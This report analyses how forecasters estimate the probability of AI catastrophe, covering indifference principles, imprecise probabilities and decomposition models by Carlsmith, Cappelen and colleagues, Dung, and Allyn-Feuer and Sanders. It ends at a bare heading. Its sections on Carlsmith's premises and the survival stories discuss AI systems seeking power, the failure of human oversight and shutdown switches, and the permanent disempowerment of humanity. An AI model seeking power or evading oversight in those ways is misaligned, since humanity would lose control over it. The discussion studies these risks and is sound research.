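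Hubinger did not separate p, the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade, from q, the chance that it then causes the deaths. If the deaths would have to come from superintelligence, a total risk above 10% means that both p and q are above 10%. If he thinks p is 50%, his q must be above 20%. Readers could not tell from the post whether he was unusually sure that superintelligence is coming or unusually pessimistic about its effects.

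Other well-known estimates are just as hard to interpret. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess."

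A looser definition of catastrophe can produce a higher probability even when experts agree about the risk of extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They defined a catastrophe as anything that caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify even if it killed nobody.

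Two days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models do the forecasting. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results. The median forecasts of four leading models give AI a 0.47% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2030, a 6% chance by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100. The institute's human experts had given 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 for a similar question. If the risk rises steadily between 2030 and 2050, the models' figures imply about 2% by the autumn of 2036, which is a fifth of the minimum Hubinger gave for a more extreme event.

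The institute argues that the models can be trusted because one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But that benchmark tested other questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt applies to the models as much as to people. The models are also not independent of human opinion. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each one searches the web and reads sources before it answers. Those sources may include the disputed estimates. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a much narrower range than people gave, but systems trained on similar text could easily share the same mistakes.

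The models also gave a direct but rough estimate of how much the risk over a short period depends on the speed of AI progress. When each model assumed that the best AI system six months later would reach the 75th percentile of that model's forecast for a general measure of ability, its estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

AIRO also covers much smaller losses of life and money. Tim Harford, an economist and Financial Times columnist, saw this as an advantage because people can observe these losses, which may be informative about the larger risks. Using small losses to estimate larger risks is close to the method that works for asteroids, but it assumes that small and large disasters have similar causes. A record of AI-enabled fraud and hacking might help to predict a much larger cyberattack but be of little use in predicting whether an AI will take control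 from humans.

Harford was otherwise sceptical. He agreed with Hinton that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, and suggested that people often make forecasts to start a conversation, attract attention or improve their reputations. He also doubted that an accurate number would be much use. Planners at a mainframe computer company once carefully forecast the total demand for computing power, but did not think seriously about whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct p(doom) would still not know which danger to prepare for. This is a fair objection to relying on a single total, but a forecast can be well justified without being useful.

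The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy*, a book on prediction, criticised predictions more broadly. She told The Irish Times that they are guesses shaped by what people want, and that too much attention to frightening ones can increase the danger by making people willing to give up power in exchange for promises of safety. The newspaper's article also shows how easily such figures get distorted, because it presents Hubinger's figure for a decade as a chance of extinction by 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over ten years means only a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

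In her book, Véliz wrote that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". She compared nine expert forecasters' 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 with the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. Some of the gap comes from disagreement, but some comes from the first estimate covering an extra hundred years and a less extreme outcome. She also thought the superforecasters were probably closer to the truth. If she has any reason for preferring their estimate, people are not entirely clueless about the risk.

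## If nothing is known about the number, what follows?

Suppose the critic is right that nobody has any reason to prefer one value of p to another. The total risk still cannot exceed q, but that does not determine what to believe about p. Philosophers and statisticians have two well-known answers. One is to give every possibility the same probability, and the other is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

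### Giving every possibility the same probability

According to the principle of indifference, a person with no reason to favour any possibility over the others should consider them all equally likely. Laplace and other early writers on probability thought this too obvious to name, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921. The principle works well when the possibilities are plainly alike. An example from Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, is whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has much evidence about this, but a credence very close to 50% is clearly right.

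Elga's other example has no clear answer. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should a passer-by be that the next object will be toothpaste? She has no statistics on what such people carry, and the possibilities don't divide naturally into equally likely cases. Elga tries 54%, 91% and 18%, and none of them looks better than the others.

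The arrival of AGI is more like the bag than like the births. Indifference between AGI arriving by the end of 2050 and not arriving by then gives p = 0.5. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next hundred years, the 24 years to the end of 2050 get 24%. Dividing the future into "by 2050", "later" and "never" gives a third. It would be a similar mistake to give a die one chance in two of showing a six because it either shows a six or does not, since five of the six faces count as "not six". We can't correct the AGI estimates by counting faces, because nobody knows how to count the ways in which AGI might arrive or fail to arrive.

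Stopping after a hundred years also assumes something an ignorant person doesn't know. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence is just a matter of time, because nothing in principle prevents it. Someone could accept this and still have no idea of the date. But she can't treat all future decades as equally likely, because there is no last one. If each decade had the same probability above zero, the total would exceed 100% after enough decades, and if each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero. She has to choose a final date or make later decades less likely, but she has no information to base either choice on.

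The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory shows how general the problem is. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about it. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less? If all lengths are equally likely, it is 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and a 1 cm cube has a face of 1 square centimetre, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The volumes run up to 8 cubic centimetres, so if all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Length, area and volume all describe the same cube, and we have no reason to treat the values of one, rather than another, as equally likely.

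Forecasts of AGI have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes the yearly hazard of AGI is constant and lies between 1% and 10%. The average wait for AGI is one divided by the hazard, so it lies between 10 and 100 years. If she spreads her credence evenly over the hazard, p for 2050 is 68%, but if she spreads it evenly over the wait, p is 42%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a similar example from climate science, where the speed at which ice falls through a cloud and the time it spends there are inversely related but describe essentially the same thing.

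| What gets equal probability | p for 2050 | R if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050, or not | 50% | 5% |
| AGI by 2050, later, or never | 33% | 3.3% |
| Each of the next hundred years | 24% | 2.4% |
| Each yearly hazard from 1% to 10% | 68% | 6.8% |
| Each average wait from 10 to 100 years | 42% | 4.2% |

(Laplace's rule, which also starts from indifference, gives 25%.)

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to fix the principle by requiring the same answer however people express the quantity. Here, that means spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of the hazard or the wait, so that a hazard between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 5% and 10%. Both descriptions then give a p of about 54%. But the result still depends on the limits. If the lowest hazard is 0.001% a year instead of 1%, p falls to 16%. A person who knew nothing would have no grounds for choosing either limit.

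The philosopher Jon Williamson (2018) defends equal probabilities as the choice that minimises the worst expected loss. Under the Brier score, for example, a 50% forecast has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, while a 90% forecast has a loss of 0.81 if the event does not occur. This is a good reason for caution once the possibilities have been listed, but if the list is a hundred possible arrival years for AGI, the same reasoning gives each year 1%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson is aware that his results depend on the language used to describe a problem, and argues that people's choice of language already reflects some of their evidence. If so, someone with no evidence about AGI has no basis for choosing the description.

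### Indifference about several safeguards

People can also apply indifference to the whole of R. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI: a scientific barrier stops progress, people ban the research, AI systems have harmless goals, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 1/16, or 6.25%.

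Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that an equally ignorant person should arrive at a higher figure. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the AI doing the overseeing is itself aligned. Suppose that half of the 50% chance of successful oversight comes from methods of this kind. Once alignment has failed, these methods cannot work, so oversight has only a 25% chance of succeeding and a 75% chance of failing. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

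He then adds a third kind of oversight, which depends on a successful ban. If the three kinds are equally likely, and both the ban and alignment have failed, the chance that oversight succeeds falls to a third of the original 50%, or one in six. The risk is then about 10.4%.

Grossi is right that safeguards can depend on each other, but the principle of indifference does not require his figures. The original 50% was already the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, and a person who is indifferent about that question can keep 6.25%. Grossi instead starts from indifference about oversight in general and then removes the methods that need alignment. As with the cube factory, the result depends on which question one is indifferent about. His adjustment also relies on a belief about how people will control AI, so anyone who accepts it knows something about the subject. Grossi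 acknowledges that the principle is controversial.

He also describes two kinds of uncertainty that the calculation leaves out. One, state-space uncertainty, is that the list of possibilities may be incomplete. People often fail to foresee what a technology will do. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first would not apply for a laser patent because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all for every other way of surviving. If the catch-all has a 50% chance of failing, the risk halves from 6.25% to about 3.1%. But if it contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is only 0.39%.

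Grossi concludes that nobody can give a number or even a range for the catch-all, but goes too far in adding that the same is probably true of the total risk. The total risk can't exceed the chance that the four known safeguards all fail, because extra safeguards can only reduce it. Discoveries could change people's estimate of that ceiling because, as Grossi warns, the unknown safeguards might interact with the known ones.

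Option uncertainty is uncertainty about what an action will lead to. In the four-layer model, an attempt to ban research either succeeds or fails. The model cannot represent the attempt itself weakening the other safeguards, which Grossi thinks could happen. Research might lose funding, AI might become powerful anyway by improving itself, and people would then understand it too poorly to control it. He suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where research slowed after Chernobyl and other accidents, leaving the world with older and less safe reactors. If he is right, a policy that lowers p may raise q, so nobody can assess it by looking at p alone.

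### Believing only a range

The other answer to ignorance is imprecise probability, which uses a range or set of numbers instead of a single one. Elga argues against this view but quotes several of its defenders. The philosopher James Joyce holds that when evidence is incomplete, we should refrain from assigning precise probabilities, not make them all equal. Keynes wrote of the price of copper in twenty years' time, or the obsolescence of a new invention, that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever."

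A range can distinguish a known probability from an unknown one, even when a single estimate would be the same for both. Suppose a gambler knows that one coin is fair and has watched it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. She has never seen a second coin tossed, and it may be biased either way. If she has to give one number for the chance of heads on the next toss, she might reasonably say 50% for both. With ranges, she can say exactly 50% for the first coin and 0% to 100% for the second.

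Many people's choices suggest that they care about this difference. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Imprecise probability can explain them, because the chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of blue could be anywhere from zero to two thirds.

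*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that people who test AI systems express probabilities as ranges. An evaluator might say that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, meaning that an error is at least as likely as getting heads on two coin tosses in a row and at most as likely as getting heads on one. The evaluator should also describe the knowledge behind the range and how strong that knowledge is.

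Formally, a person's beliefs are a set of credence functions, each of which assigns a precise probability to every claim under consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. The range for a claim runs from the lowest probability any member gives it to the highest. The person thinks one event more likely than another if every member does, and has no view on which is more likely if the members disagree.

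If p lies between 0.1 and 0.6 and q lies between 0.05 and 0.5, multiplying the lowest figures together and the highest figures together gives a range for R of 0.5% to 30%. That range may be too wide, because the lowest p and the lowest q may come from different members. Suppose the committee has two members. One thinks AGI by 2050 is unlikely but would be very dangerous, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5. The other has p = 0.6 and q = 0.05. Their values for R are 5% and 3%, a much narrower range than 0.5% to 30%.

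A range can also arise when each input is precise but nobody knows how the inputs are related. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to AGI by 2050 and 0.7 to alignment methods still being unreliable by then. The chance of both is at least 0.3, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3 and anything above 1 must be overlap. It is at most 0.6, the smaller of the two. It equals their product, 0.42, only if neither event makes the other more or less likely.

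If the critic's first claim is entirely true, p should range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call such a range vacuous because it excludes nothing. R then ranges from r to q, or from 0 to q in the simple model. A vacuous range for p seems to describe total ignorance more faithfully than p = 0.5 does, but it has a serious drawback.

### Why a vacuous range cannot learn

Suppose that AI systems take over most programming by 2028, and that everyone agrees this was four times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2050 as it was if AGI will not. By Bayes' rule, a committee member who began with a probability of p now has:

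4p / (1 + 3p)

A member who started at 50% moves to 80%, and one who started at 10% moves to 31%, but members who started at 0% or 100% don't move. Every probability in between is still held by some member, so the range is still 0% to 100%. Removing the two members at the extremes would not help, because others can start arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%.

The table shows what happens to three ranges after one such observation and after four independent ones.

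| Starting range for p | After one observation | After four observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1% to 99% | 4% to 99.7% | 72% to almost 100% |
| 10% to 60% | 31% to 86% | 97% to 99.7% |

Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Someone with a vacuous range for AGI by 2050 could watch AI systems run companies and win scientific prizes, or watch progress stop for twenty years, without changing the range at all. Only proof, such as the arrival of AGI, would change it. A critic who says that p is unknowable now but that better evidence might settle it later therefore cannot have a vacuous range.

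The statistician Peter Walley, one of the main developers of imprecise probability, accepted this consequence. He thought that vacuous ranges were trivial models of a trivial state and of little use in practice, but that evidence could still narrow a range that was close to vacuous, as the second row of the table shows. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that a vacuous range is ever a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to drop any committee member who considered the actual evidence extremely unlikely.

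These remedies raise the question of how to choose the starting range. People adopted ranges so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence, and a person with no evidence has no reason to begin at 1% to 99% instead of 0.1% to 99.9%. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma in which new evidence either leaves a person's range unchanged or changes it only because the person did something that seems to conflict with following the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, raises the problem as an objection to including every credence function compatible with the evidence. Seamus Bradley argues that, despite inertia, some imprecise models do better than precise ones at learning from evidence and at ignoring irrelevant differences in how people describe a problem.

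### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can also widen a person's range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2050 a probability of exactly 50%, and watches whether the leading companies publish much less research next year. If AGI is not coming by 2050, she puts the chance of a large drop in publishing at 50%. If it is coming, the companies might become secretive, or they might publish more to attract investors, so she can say only that the chance of a large drop is between 20% and 80%.

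Bayes' rule gives AGI by 2050 a probability range of 29% to 62% whether or not publication drops. The forecaster therefore knows in advance that either result will replace her precise 50% estimate with a wide range.

Roger White used a more extreme version to argue against imprecise probabilities. He takes a sentence that a person knows nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on heads. He hides with paint which side is heads. Before the toss, her credence in heads is 50%. If the sentence lands face up, the coin has landed heads only if the sentence is true, so her range for heads becomes 0% to 100%. The same happens if the negation lands face up. It seems absurd that reading a sentence she has no opinion about should move her from 50% to that range.

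Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that the standard version of imprecise probability can lead to inconsistent beliefs here, if people's present credences should match what they expect to believe later. Defenders reply that the range leaves out part of what the person believes. In the publication example, a committee member who expects secrecy if AGI is coming moves to 62% after a drop in publication and to 29% without one, while a member who expects more publicity does the reverse. The range is the same whether or not publication drops, but the members' changes are reversed. Each member has updated correctly, and they disagree because nobody knows what a drop would mean.

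Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* also shows that similar losses of opinion occur under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is a weaker reason to prefer single numbers. Dilation may still be unwelcome to anyone who hopes more research will always reduce the disagreement about AGI.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's main objection to ranges concerns the choices they permit. Suppose a woman has a range of 10% to 80% for rain tomorrow, and cares only about how much money she makes. A bookmaker tells her that he will offer her two bets, one immediately after the other:

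- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Taking both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with a single probability for rain will always find at least one bet worth taking, because Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But the woman's committee disagrees about both bets. Bet A, for example, has an expected gain of $12.50 if the chance of rain is 10% and an expected loss of $5 if it is 80%. If she may refuse a bet whenever her committee disagrees, she can refuse A and then B, and give up a guaranteed $5.

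Elga rejects several rules that would prevent this. The person offered the bets could act as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range. But then she should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and evidence too vague to support a precise probability also seems too vague to support a precise price. She could become more confident of rain after refusing Bet A, but her refusal is not evidence about the weather. She could plan to accept B if she refuses A. But once she has refused A, the possible gains and losses from B are the same as if nobody had offered her A, so it is unclear why A should affect her choice. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences.

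In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdrew part of his earlier argument, accepting that a well-known cautious rule avoids the problem. The rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected result. A woman who follows it can foresee that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will then accept B to guarantee the $5, so she accepts A. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

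Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that gives the right result for Elga's bets, but then constructs a harder puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no good decision rule existed, ranges of probabilities could still describe belief accurately. People sometimes cannot compare their options, and whatever the reason, this causes trouble over a series of choices.

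Even if Elga were right, his argument would not supply a value for p. He says that two people with the same evidence might rationally have different credences, as long as each credence is precise. One forecaster could give AGI by 2050 a probability of 18% and another could give it 91%, and neither would have made the mistake he describes. The critic could still complain that nobody can defend one of these figures against the other.

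### Whether anyone is this ignorant

A person who knew nothing about p could still say that it is at least as high for 2100 as for 2050. She could not call AGI by 2050 likely, unlikely or remote. Not knowing the inputs therefore doesn't justify dismissing the risk, because that requires a low p, a low q, or a reason to disregard the danger even if it is real.

It is hard to find anyone who knows this little about when AGI will arrive. Someone with a vacuous range for AGI by next Christmas, from 0% to 100%, would have to consider 0.001% and 99.999% equally acceptable. But most critics of AI forecasts would be astonished if AGI arrived that soon, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones.

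The evidence also counts against some extreme views. If AGI had had a 10% chance of arriving in every year since 1956, the chance of seventy years passing without it would have been less than one in a thousand. A committee member who believed in a constant chance that high should now have almost no influence, but this doesn't affect a member who thinks the chance has risen recently. A member who gives AGI by 2050 a probability of one in a million needs to explain why AI has passed so many tests earlier than forecasters expected.

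A range of 10% to 90% would cover nearly all the forecasts for 2050 described earlier. Nobody can say exactly why it should begin at 10% and not 7%, and Elga notes that its boundaries should perhaps be vague too. But evidence can change this range, unlike a vacuous one, and a single observation of the kind described above would move it to between 31% and 97%. With q = 0.1, the starting range gives a total risk of 1% to 9%, which is wide but excludes both zero and the 10% ceiling.

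Someone confident that machines cannot match human thought could defend a lower limit of 1% or less. But she would be relying on a theory about minds or machines, which others can question, rather than on ignorance.

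## Does splitting the risk into steps make the answer more reliable?

A forecaster who knows something about AI may still find it hard to judge the risk of catastrophe in one go. Many researchers therefore use decomposition, which splits an event into steps and gives each step its own probability. R = p × q is a decomposition into two steps, and the same rule works for any number:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

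The equation holds no matter how closely A, B and C are related, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. But it contains no information about AI, so splitting the risk into steps makes the answer more reliable only if people can judge the steps better than the overall risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone intending it. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

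His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
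| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The total is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The first premise corresponds to p. Carlsmith based his 65% on Open Philanthropy's research, expert opinion and his own judgment, and invited readers with different forecasts to use their own number. A reader who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but accepts the other five probabilities gets a total of 7.9%, less than three percentage points above Carlsmith's. If she thinks the chance is only 10%, her total is 0.8%. Premises 3 and 5 lower the total more than the first does, and certainty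 about either one would raise Carlsmith's total to 12.8%.

APS systems are not quite the same as AGI, because they need to beat humans only at some powerful tasks. The first premise is also only that people could build them, not that anyone will. If we count the incentives in the second premise as part of arrival, p is 52% and q is 9.9%. The ceiling on Carlsmith's total then rises from 8% to about 10%, which is still too low for anyone to get an alarming figure from his model just by assuming fast progress. If his later estimate is still the product of the six premises, he can't have reached it only by expecting APS systems sooner, because even certainty about the first premise gives less than 8%.

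Carlsmith had limited confidence in his numbers. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. A total of 40% requires the last five premises to multiply to at least 40%, about five times the product of his published estimates for them. So the upper end of his range depends mostly on his estimates of what happens after APS systems become feasible.

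### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive, whereas Carlsmith listed what has to go wrong. The four are a technical plateau (scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival), a cultural plateau (a ban stops AI from becoming that powerful), alignment (powerful AI has harmless goals) and oversight (people detect and disable dangerous systems). Grossi used these four in his calculation. The paper calculates the chance of doom by multiplying the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Doom here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or domination by AI so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include a future in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom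 in their private lives.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the method with five imaginary people. The percentage for each survival story is conditional on the stories to its left having failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | p | q | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
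| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The columns for p and q were added for this report and follow from the paper. Extremely powerful AI arrives if both plateaus fail, so p is the product of the probabilities of those two failures, and q is the product of the probabilities that alignment and oversight fail. If powerful AI were certain to arrive, the moderate optimist's estimate of the chance of doom would rise from 6.25% to 25%, and the strong optimist's would rise only to 1%.

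Cappelen and colleagues observe that small differences multiply into large ones, but they make two arithmetic mistakes. They write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between the two estimates of doom. The estimates of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three. They also calculate a 24% to 81% chance of doom for someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. The lower end should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

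The p in this model covers a few thousand years, so it hardly depends on when powerful AI arrives. Even if the chance of arrival were only 0.1% each year, the chance of arrival within 3,000 years would be 95%. The remaining uncertainty is whether such AI is possible and whether people could prevent it for that long. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that either barrier would last. Critics of current AI say that it lacks the right design or will run out of human writing to learn from, but these may be obstacles for decades rather than millennia. An AI accident might lead to a ban, just as nuclear accidents slowed the building of reactors, but no such ban has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

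The long horizon also raises q. Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous AI exists, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard ultimately depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. They also expect developers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones. If oversight had a 0.05% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 78% chance of doing so within 3,000 years. An estimate of the risk by 2050 or 2070 therefore needs lower values for both factors than this model uses.

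Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% on reasonable assumptions. If the chance of a plateau is at most 80%, powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving, and keeping the risk of doom below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They find that much optimism hard to defend, but the multiplication does not rule it out. Carlsmith's later premises imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, which gives a total risk of 1.6% when multiplied by a 20% chance of arrival. The two estimates cover different events and time horizons, but a careful person who is worried about AI can evidently believe that the risk after arrival is that low.

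### Dung's two bounds

In the commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung, a philosopher who has made his own argument for existential risk from AI, proposed combining the two methods. Any list of ways to destroy humanity will probably leave some out, so an estimate based on it will be too low and gives a lower bound on the risk. A list of ways to survive will probably leave some out too, which makes the estimated risk too high and gives an upper bound.

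Carlsmith accepted that an AI could seek power without fitting all six premises of his report. For instance, someone might build it out of scientific curiosity even though there was no strong incentive to do so. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two to his estimate. He also left out catastrophes in which people use AI against each other. Dung suggests adding up the probabilities of separate destruction scenarios, without counting any future twice, so that the lower bound on the risk rises as the list grows.

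Dung describes one missing survival story, in which there are many superhuman AI systems, some or all hostile to human goals. None destroys humanity, because the others would stop any system that tried to take control. Similarly, no single human can cause an existential catastrophe, and people who might want to would struggle to organise in large numbers. Cappelen and colleagues classed such worlds as oversight, but humans may not be overseeing anything in them. Like Grossi, Dung thinks a catch-all category would not solve the problem.

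In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and were happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story. They were less sure that having many AI systems makes people safer. If half the systems were aligned and they all bargained peacefully, humans might get about half of the world's resources, which is better than a 50% chance of losing everything. But the systems might fight instead, or the hostile ones might be more capable because nobody had sacrificed any of their abilities for safety.

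They also doubted that missing stories make the upper bound much too high. Suppose a host estimates the chance that a friend will come to a party. She considers illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and multiplies the chances that each does not happen. Her answer is only an upper bound on the chance he comes, since something else might keep him at home, but it is probably close. This comparison makes their model look more reliable than it is, because the host knows from many past parties why guests stay away, while nobody has watched a civilisation live alongside superhuman AI.

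If one person makes both estimates, the gap between the two bounds is the probability she gives to futures that are on neither her list of ways to be destroyed nor her list of ways to survive. Suppose she gives the first list a total of 5% and the second a total of 80%. Her bounds on the chance of destruction are then 5% and 20%, and the gap is 15%. Adding scenarios to either list moves probability out of that 15%. Dung points out that if her lower bound is higher than her upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

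Carlsmith's revised estimate of the risk by 2070 is above 10%, while the moderate optimist's estimate for the next few thousand years is 6.25%. These estimates are inconsistent if they cover the same kind of catastrophe, because a catastrophe before 2070 also falls within the longer period. They might be compatible, though, because Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe, and Cappelen and colleagues could count it as survival.

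Dung's argument covers only the error of leaving stories out. The estimates for the listed stories can also be wrong in either direction, in which case neither figure is necessarily a bound. If the correct probability for Carlsmith's third premise were 10% instead of 40%, his product would fall to 1.3%. Adding two points for cases outside the premises would bring the risk to 3.3%, still below his supposed lower bound of 5.1%. If each survival story had a 40% chance instead of 50%, the probability of doom would be 13%, about twice the moderate optimist's supposed upper bound. The bounds are useful for checking whether a person's views are consistent, but they can't show that the true risk lies between them.

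### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Decomposition can also be used to estimate p alone. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 0.4%, far below the 10% to 45% given by the judges of the Open Philanthropy essay contest they had entered. Both worked on AI, Sanders at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK, and they accepted that AGI was likely eventually and might threaten humanity.

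They set a high bar. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that does nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that people have already put to use at scale. They gave ten conditions for reaching it by 2043, each conditional on the ones before:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
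| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

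The product is indeed 0.4%. Most of the reduction comes from the first five conditions, which multiply to 1.1% even if nothing derails progress.

The 16% estimate has the most detailed reasoning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how much computing the human brain does and allowed for AGI needing up to ten thousand times more or less. They concluded that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve no more than about a hundredfold in fifteen years. To meet the price, AGI would therefore probably need software that uses much less computing than the brain does.

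Part of the gap between 0.4% and the judges' credences comes from the definition of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the contest's wording as requiring deployment at scale, and they expected spectacular AI to arrive without meeting that requirement. An AI that could do any office job but not plumbing would fail their test. It might still be dangerous, so multiplying their 0.4% by a value of q leaves out most of the futures worth worrying about. They anticipated this objection, and argued that a one-off attack by a superintelligence doesn't depend on whether AI can do ordinary jobs cheaply, and that the contest must have been about dangers from AI doing economic work in bulk. But either kind of danger would count towards R.

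### The multiple-stage fallacy

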